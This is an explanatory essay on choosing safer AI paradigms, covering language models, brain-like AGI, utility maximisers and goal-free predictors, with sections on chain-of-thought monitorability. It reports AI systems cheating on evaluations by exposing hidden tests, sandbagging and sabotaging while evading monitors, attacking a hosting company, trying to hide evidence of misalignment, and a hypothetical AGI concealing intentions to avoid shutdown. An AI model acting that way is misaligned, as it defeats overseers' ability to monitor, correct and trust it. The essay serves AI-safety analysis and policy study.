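# Choosing which AI architectures to favour by comparing alternative paths to advanced AI

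## The question and the four kinds of AI being compared

Developers can build artificial intelligence in several different ways. A chess engine that searches through millions of positions works very differently from a chatbot that learned by predicting text, even though both may play decent chess. A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic design and training method, and today's dominant paradigm is the large language model. Some researchers, funders and lawmakers think the choice of paradigm will affect how dangerous the most capable systems turn out to be, and they would like to push development toward designs they judge safer. Because they can't rerun history to compare paradigms, they have to argue from paradigm counterfactuals, which are reasoned accounts of how AI development would go if a different paradigm led.

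Suppose a charitable foundation has fifty million dollars to spend in late 2026 and wants to lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events. Three groups have applied. The first trains language models and promises to spend the money on making them safer. The second is a laboratory of neuroscientists and engineers who hope to reproduce the brain's learning methods in software. The third wants to build a system that predicts and explains things but has no goals. To choose between them, the foundation needs to know how safe each product would be if it worked, how likely it is to work, whether the money would make it arrive sooner, and whether the companies now building language models would change course because of it. Funding the group whose product looks safest could raise the total risk if it created another powerful technology to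 race over without changing the existing race.

### Some terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't specify how the AI works, so quite different machines could meet it, and the order in which they arrive might matter. In *The first future and the best future*, Katja Grace (2024) expects a quite different sequence of events if the first AI near human level is an emulation of a human brain than if it resembles GPT, because the systems people build now shape the ones they build next.

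*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A system's degree of agency depends on how strongly goals direct its behaviour, how much it knows and how well it reasons, and which actions it can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but can barely act on the world. An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions.

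Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a policy. Developers let the system act, score the results with a number, the reward, and adjust the system so that it collects more. Written out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is a training signal, and the finished system may end up pursuing something else. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which is goal misspecification. They may also reward the right thing and still get a system that has picked up a different goal, one that happened to produce the same behaviour during training and comes apart from it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, goal misgeneralisation.

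An AI system is aligned when nothing of this kind has gone wrong. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who in 2014 used the word for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". Engineers often mean only that the system does what its developers and users intend. This second sense is more useful for comparing paradigms because it also applies to the weak systems that people can test today.

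### Speeding some technologies up relative to others

Choosing between AI paradigms on safety grounds is one case of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, the world probably cannot prevent its development, because there are many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. People can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those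 that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanoweapons before many states can make the weapons.

The same passage contains a small paradigm counterfactual. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and having it early would shorten the period in which nanotechnology could do damage without an adequate defence. He allowed one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence comes through uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, rather than through artificial intelligence, then nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. A judgement about which path to superintelligence is safer could therefore reverse the order in which he recommended developing the two technologies.

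Convergence Analysis, a research group, traces how later writers extended the idea from technologies to intellectual progress in general. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, bases the case for it on Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some technology could provide. If that is even roughly right, people can mostly change only when those capabilities arrive. Sandberg divides helpful technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a power plant. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), which Sandberg co-wrote, recommends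 the approach to governments and philanthropic funders, with synthetic biology and AI as the main examples.

In this scheme, a safer AI paradigm is a substitute, so it has to meet the demanding standard of doing the job people wanted the risky technology for. Goal-free predictors might not meet that standard if customers want a machine that acts. They could still serve as a safety technology by checking what other companies' agents propose to do. The foundation in the example would be funding different things in the two cases, because a substitute has to win the market, while a checker only has to be installed by the companies that win it.

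Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, went through Bostrom's passage paragraph by paragraph in January 2024 and came away doubtful. He mainly objects that people disagree about which technologies are protective. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts held that it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and therefore readier to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments power over people's minds. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is.

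Nielsen also noticed that the sorting changes with people's current worries. In 2002, more people publicly feared nanotechnology than superintelligence, and superintelligence went on the list of things to speed up. Nielsen suspects that few would put it there now, though he is coming to think it at least plausible that protective work will need it. His other objections are more about the strategy than the labels. He thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, because an imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock is worth fitting even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition, for example, seems to have stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies simply by making them expensive. The strategy also assumes that more technology will solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power toward the people who build it. He also raises what he calls the stability problem,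 which is that aligning one system does nothing to align the systems that an enemy builds, or those that a tiny team builds a few years later at a fraction of the cost.

Nielsen does not reject the idea. He thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology is helpful or harmful, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. People struggle to predict the long-run effects of investing in something new, so he asks for regular re-evaluation by independent judges from diverse backgrounds. Sandberg, who is much friendlier to the strategy, concedes that it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and of mixed value. That concern applies to paradigms for advanced AI, which are about as general-purpose as technologies get.

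The foundation's task is a little easier than this suggests, because it only has to decide whether things go better when brain-like AI comes first than when language models do. It doesn't have to decide whether brain-like AI, taken alone, would do more good than harm. Two people who disagree about the value of AI altogether may still agree on which should come first. Sandberg similarly observes that people often disagree about a technology's consequences but disagree less about what would make it safer. But the ranking also has to cover the stability problem, because a safe paradigm removes little risk if everyone else is still free to build the unsafe one.

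### The four kinds

To make a language model, developers train a neural network to predict how text continues, using a very large amount of mostly human writing. They then train it on people's judgements of its answers and, increasingly, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Adding tools and a loop that feeds their results back to the model makes it a language model agent, which carries out tasks over many steps. Nobody writes down the system's goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suspect that the goals come from two sources. Learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads the system to imitate human drives too, and training on approval rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it.

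Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that learns continually by model-based reinforcement learning, as some neuroscientists and AI researchers think the human brain does. Such a system learns a world model, which predicts how the world behaves and what would follow from an action, and uses it to plan. The world model improves by comparing its predictions with what then happens. A separate reward signal plays the role that pain, hunger and the social instincts play in people, and programmers would have to write the code that produces it. Over its lifetime, the system would develop goals by coming to value whatever has accompanied reward in its experience. Language models also undergo reinforcement learning, but it builds on competence that comes largely from human text. A brain-like learner would get most of its competence from its own experience, so its programmers could rely much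 less on it acquiring human habits.

In an explicit-utility agent the objective sits in a place of its own, separate from the system's knowledge. Developers may train the world model P on observations in the ordinary way. They then supply a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the system chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

that is, the value of each outcome s, weighted by the probability that the action leads to it and summed over all outcomes. A chess program that searches a tree of moves and scores the positions at the end is a narrow example. It contrasts with a neural network that proposes a move at once, whose preferences lie scattered through its connections. The goals of an explicit-utility agent come from whoever writes U, or from a separate procedure that estimates U from human behaviour. An engineer can therefore read and edit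 the objective without retraining the rest, at least in principle. Whether anyone can write an objective worth maximising is another matter.

Non-agentic AI is built to predict and explain, with no goals about how the world should turn out. The best-developed proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, many of them at the non-profit laboratory LawZero. Developers would first convert their sources into statements that distinguish facts from reports, so that most texts enter the data as "someone claimed x" and few as plain "x". They would then train a predictor Q to approximate

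Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

the probability that statement y is true in context x, starting from prior assumptions P₀ and taking the dataset D into account. The dataset stays fixed, and no signal about what happens after the predictor gives an answer ever reaches the training. Bengio and colleagues put whatever agency an application needs into ordinary program code around the predictor. That code withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too far. Goals enter this design from outside, and they can enter easily. A user who asks the system how to achieve something, acts on the reply, and keeps feeding back what happened has made an agent out of it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025.

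Real systems mix these kinds. A language model contains some sort of world model, since it could not predict text about the world so well without one, and a programmer can put a language model inside a planner with a hand-written objective. A brain-like learner would have a world model at its centre. Scientist AI is meant, among other uses, to sit between a conventional agent and the outside world and block dangerous actions. The combined system is then an agent with a goal-free component. The paradigms differ mostly in which training signal has the most influence on what the system learns, and in where someone would have to look to find the goals.

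### Where things stand, and what people can choose

As of October 2026, the leading general-purpose systems are language models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which companies deploy as agents. The other three kinds are research programmes with a small fraction of the funding. Systems with explicit objectives work well in games and other narrow settings. No one has built a brain-like general AI. The predictor paper of July 2026 offers a formal safety argument for a single component. It gives requirements for the stage that turns raw sources into contextualised statements, but no finished algorithm. *R²AI* (2025) divides safety research into making AI safe after developers have built it, through fine-tuning, attack testing and filters, and making safe AI from the start. It describes the first approach as dominant. Scientist AI belongs to the second.

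People who want to influence which paradigm leads have to do it through the decisions they can make now about what to publish, fund and regulate. These decisions differ in who makes them and whether they are reversible.

A researcher who works out some trick of the brain's learning can decide alone whether to publish it, and publication cannot be undone. Sandberg gives the cautionary example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, the censors let it into the open literature, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Such decisions also suffer from what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning researchers each hold a dangerous result, and each judges separately whether releasing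 it would do harm, the chance that at least one of them misjudges rises with their number.

The reasoning reverses for funding. A good project needs only one funder to see its merit, so the mistakes of other funders matter less, and a funder can stop paying next year. But grants have lasting effects because they train people. The blogger who reprinted Grace's note added that heavy investment in language models is producing researchers who know little else, and that this will be hard to correct once the people who could have taught other approaches are gone.

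Unlike publishing and funding, regulation binds people who disagree, but it needs a government. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, AI risk management remains largely voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Capability evaluations and incident reports make sense for a model of any design. A law that favoured one paradigm would also need a test that a court could use to tell an agent from a predictor, but agency is a matter of degree in the definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

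## How strong the safety case for language models is

Language models are the only paradigm the foundation could fund without betting on an unproven design, and some researchers have argued that they are also unusually safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this case in 2023 while defending an evaluation team he had helped start. The team wanted to publish what language model agents could and couldn't do, and critics feared that this would speed up the agents' development. Christiano replied that speeding up these particular systems would do much less harm than they supposed, and might even do some good.

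### The argument of 2023

He had in mind agents like AutoGPT, a program that anyone could wrap around an existing language model. Suppose a user tells such an agent to organise a conference. The program prompts the model for a list of steps, and the model generates one that includes finding venues, comparing prices and writing to speakers. Separate calls to the model then carry out each step and pass on the results as ordinary text. If the agent books a hall with no wheelchair access, the user can find the step in the log that omitted accessibility.

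At each step the model produces something like its best guess at what a competent person would do, so every action is subject to human judgement or an imitation of it. Christiano expected even the models of 2023 to avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Developers also don't have to express the goal as a number that the agent could inflate. By contrast, a system trained from start to finish to maximise conference registrations might register fake people, because registrations are what its training measures. Christiano judged that language model agents could reach "human-level usefulness before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

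Christiano also expected the models inside the agents to stay comparatively weak. If a good surrounding program gets strong work out of a modest model, the world reaches any given level of capability with less powerful individual models. This matters for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. He thought the danger grew with the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end, as one unit judged by its final result. On that view, deception is less likely in a modest model inside a human-written program than in an enormous model.

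He was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, even though he guessed that each day of acceleration now would lead to half a day of slower progress later. He would have hesitated to speed up their development deliberately for the sake of safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that companies wouldn't build agents this way for long. He said AutoGPT didn't really work, and he knew of hardly any task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. (Another commenter gave Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent, as an example where the surrounding program clearly did help.) Habryka also argued that training on human ratings already rewarded short answers, which pushed planning inside the network. He expected developers to train whole agents by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, and he ranked this "among the worst ways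 AI could develop" for anyone who wants systems that are easy to align. Christiano thought end-to-end training would change performance marginally at most, probably less than training on human ratings had.

Both men thought that an agent made of readable parts would be safer than one shaped as a whole by reinforcement learning, but they disagreed about which the industry would build. When another commenter asked Christiano why he wanted reinforcement learning at all, he said he favoured a process-based kind, in which an overseer scores each action on its merits without waiting to see its results. He admitted that this might not be commercially competitive, in which case developers would have to reintroduce training on outcomes.

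### What companies trained instead

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards large-scale training on outcomes. Developers trained earlier language models almost entirely on text that people had written or answers that people had rated. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, depend heavily on rewards for correct results, however the model reaches them.

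This training makes a language model more like the other paradigms. A model that learns to program by passing tests gets part of its skill from its own trial and error, as a brain-like learner would, and a smaller share from human writing. The tests are also an objective that somebody wrote down, as in an explicit-utility agent, but they are part of the training setup and aren't written into the model. The developer therefore has to write a measure worth maximising, but still doesn't get a model with a readable goal.

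The model's prose can change too. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted away from legible English when researchers tuned them on outcomes. The best choice of architecture may also change. While learning from existing text, a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, can process every position in the text at once. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one position to the next, so it has to work through the text in order, which makes it slow to train. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its text piece by piece, so the transformer's advantage shrinks. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, suggests that companies may now do enough reinforcement learning for recurrent designs to be worthwhile. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AGI, expects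 another paradigm to supersede language models altogether. If he is wrong, future language models may still lack some of the properties that made Christiano trust them.

### Cheating, and an attack

The clearest test of Christiano's expectation about reward hacking came from METR, the successor to the team he had been defending. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. For example, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

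METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range that the tasks can measure. Excluding them leaves several of the longest tasks without data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, and it warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

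Even the lowest estimate exceeds a full working day, so reward hacking was already distorting the measurements by the time these agents could do a day's work. Christiano had expected AI to become useful before reward hacking became a problem. It is fair to say that his argument never covered Sol, because it assumed that human judgement would guide each step, whereas outcome-based training had shaped Sol. But that defence is of little use to a funder, who has to judge the language models that companies actually build.

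In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models, acting on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No reasonable overseer would have approved the attack, so it counts against the claim that language models avoid what people find unacceptable. It is also the best example of an advantage of language models, which is that people can read their reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

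METR found some comfort in Sol's misbehaviour for a similar reason. The model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credits OpenAI's practices, including its refusal to train against the written reasoning, because such training would teach a model to keep its intentions out of it. The argument has an awkward consequence, which METR accepts. If the next models misbehave much less, people might have more reason to worry, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Among the incidents that OpenAI reported were attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

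### Why the reasoning is readable

By 2026, the safety case for language models depended less on models taking only steps that a person would approve and more on people being able to read those steps. Researchers call the text a model writes while working towards an answer its chain of thought. They call a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from its behaviour, including this text, whether it is about to do harm.

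Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to, though this may not last. The second is that hard problems require them to. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers and then emits a token, which is a word or part of a word. In the standard design, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Any sufficiently long train of thought therefore has to pass through the text.

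Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a quantity, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through anything interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since worked out a version that companies could report. For a standard transformer it comes to roughly

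D ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, h is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens gets 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920 steps. If the developers run every token through the whole stack twice, the depth doubles to 9,840. If they let the model feed its internal state back to itself for a thousand rounds without writing anything, the depth is nearly five million. Redwood knows of no open model with a written chain of thought that exceeds 17,000.

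The measure tracks how much reasoning could go unwritten, not whether the written part makes sense. Redwood counts text as interpretable if the model first learned to use it by imitating material people can understand, even if later reinforcement learning has made it unreadable. A company could therefore keep its models' depth constant for years while their reasoning became impossible to follow.

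A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, their chain of thought mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The article also reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another for violations in a security simulation. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why, or give the number of records. The institute points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other researchers' tests, though, the written reasoning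 helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that sends each token through the same block of layers more than once before the model writes anything. Kahn reports that in some studies such looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The news site Forkast reports controllability scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign of messages concealed in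 innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of control as a safeguard.

The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Given METR's reasoning from June, it is unclear whether Astra misbehaved less or only less noticeably. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation. Its *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better results on a safety evaluation also tended to do better in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, whereas a model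 that behaved well only when tested would do the reverse. But people detect misbehaviour in real use partly through the same kind of monitoring, so this evidence doesn't fully settle the question.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the loops. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a bigger ordinary model would also need to write less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes this as fairly reassuring, since a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. The post's greater concern is that a company with a looped model might be able to increase the number of loops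 after training, whereas deepening an ordinary model means training a larger one.

It is unclear whether using many loops would be worthwhile. One published model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. But even small increases in depth may matter. The post cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could do without writing anything down. If that held, doubling the layers would lengthen the tasks about sixfold. According to the post, the figure is uncertain and repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

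At least one test suggests that Astra does more unwritten reasoning than its rivals. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* mentions an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task with no written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Christiano hoped for the reverse, with individually weak models doing strong work by writing to each other.

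OpenAI's researchers now expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, whatever their architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. GPT-6.2 Astra fits the pattern. OpenAI found that it evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, while scoring about the same on most alignment evaluations, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

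Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's eventual output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to produce reasoning that satisfies one. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because it was trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. It is unclear whether the method would work in a frontier company's training run.

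Language models also have an advantage that the rival paradigms can't yet match, which is that people can often read their reasoning. They start from an enormous body of human writing, and Korbak and colleagues think this is why they use words in roughly the way people do when they reason. A model that cheats often writes in English beforehand that it is going to. The other two applicants to the foundation have no cheating rates to report, but only because nobody can yet give METR's tasks to a brain-like general AI or a finished Scientist AI. Language models' safety record therefore looks poor partly because they are the only one of the three that can be tested this way.

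### Readable reasoning as a rule for choosing architectures

If safety depends so much on reading a model's reasoning, companies could refuse designs that hide it. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed a mild form of this in July 2025. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. Under their proposal, a company considering a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought would weigh whether to go ahead and, if it released the model, explain the decision publicly. They did not propose a ban, partly because supervising the reasoning directly might one day improve alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

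*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes any safety case of this kind conditional on the most advanced AIs either continuing to resemble language models with readable reasoning or having another model translate their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, took a similar position in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that can't reason at length without writing the reasoning down, until methods for inspecting a network's insides give similar insight.

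All else is rarely equal when one design costs much less to run. Eight months later *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that Astra used loops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought it might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors could take the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI's effects at the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead the writing of an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

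The rule did not specify how much hidden reasoning was too much, so OpenAI could use loops and still maintain that it was protecting readability, and it may well have been right. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies report the serial depth of every model near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures. Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they trade performance against monitorability. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

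Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all co-authors of the 2025 paper. In an open letter, they argued that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising these concerns. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. As Understanding AI notes, outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

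On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will check, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. It will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

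## Whether brain-inspired AI research should be discouraged

The foundation's second applicant, the laboratory that hopes to reproduce the brain's learning methods in software, has no product to test. The worry is what it might discover and publish while developing one. Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AGI to replace language models, thinks some brain research would make the arrival of brain-like AGI much safer and some would make it more dangerous. He also thinks the neuroscientists who know most about AI mostly do the more dangerous kind.

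### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes explains the theory behind this view in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. He calls the first group the learning subsystem and estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum and the cerebellum. At birth these regions produce more or less random output, and experience shapes them into something useful, much as training shapes a neural network that starts from random numbers.

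The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, is the steering subsystem. Genes specify most of its wiring. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires, because it consists of many specific rules. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps, and an underfed animal feels hungry, finds food more rewarding and becomes less fertile.

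The steering subsystem also sends rewards to the learning subsystem. On this account, human and squirrel cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to pursue status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

This raises a puzzle about how rewards could depend on learned ideas. Genes can build a detector for a dark shape expanding overhead, which to a mouse usually means a hawk, and wire it to the circuits for running away. People also feel dread when they think about their debts, but genes can't build a detector for an unpaid bill, because nothing in the genome specifies which neurons in the cortex will come to represent bills.

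Byrnes proposes that the two subsystems communicate through circuits he calls thought assessors. Each assessor receives activity from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal that the steering subsystem is about to produce. In the simplest version, the assessor computes

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

and, once the real signal s arrives, changes each weight by

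η · (s − prediction) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of one neuron, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the assessor, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a toddler touches a hot stove while the radio is playing. The pain signal is 1, so the connections from neurons representing the stove and the radio both get stronger. On other days the radio plays and nothing hurts, so its connection weakens again. The next time the toddler reaches for the stove, the assessor predicts pain before contact, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction without containing any concept of a stove.

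Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who has championed the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict responses such as crying or fleeing. Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter in response to mild signs of danger when there is no other reason for alarm, as when a baby is tickled. An assessor then learns which situations tend to accompany laughter. Over the years those situations become more abstract, until an adult laughs at a joke or an awkward silence.

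### How much of the theory has evidence behind it

The evidence is strongest for the steering subsystem. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, and Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These regions seem to be involved in feelings that most people would call higher.

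Chen and Macosko also argue from cell types. When several teams mapped the whole mouse brain by gene expression, they found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum repeated much the same types many times over. Neuroscientists had expected the most variety in the cortex, and one had guessed that it had as many as a thousand types. The mapping results are what one would expect if a general-purpose learning system grows by adding copies of a standard unit, while a system of specific rules grows by adding new rules. But the review is not peer-reviewed, and Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the concept and for help with the writing, so it isn't an independent test. Anyone who thinks that instincts depend on the hypothalamus would probably have predicted the same pattern.

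There is also evidence that the brain computes elaborate rewards for itself. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to whether a note was closer to or further from the memorised version, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. Marblestone takes both findings as signs that something like thought assessors exists.

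The assessors are still a conjecture, as are Byrnes's accounts of how particular social instincts work. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, says the details are far from validated and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be something of a fishing expedition.

Neuroscientists also dispute the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as broadly agreeing with him that it does. He expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If part of what makes people care about each other is built into the cortex, then understanding the cortex would also teach programmers something about motives, and it would make much less sense to separate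 safe from dangerous brain research by subsystem.

### The argument about order

If Byrnes is right and someone works out the cortex's learning algorithm next year, they would still have to write a reward function, in place of the steering subsystem, to get a working AGI. Byrnes thinks they would need a few human-like ingredients, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language, at least early in training. They could leave out the social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths lack some of these but can still understand science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly, even though the answers don't motivate them.

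Programmers would then add whatever goal they wanted, such as increasing a company's bank balance. This would work well for a while and earn them publications and promotions. It would stop working when the system became clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's computers. The system might also hide its intentions, since a good planner would foresee that its programmers would otherwise switch it off and change the reward.

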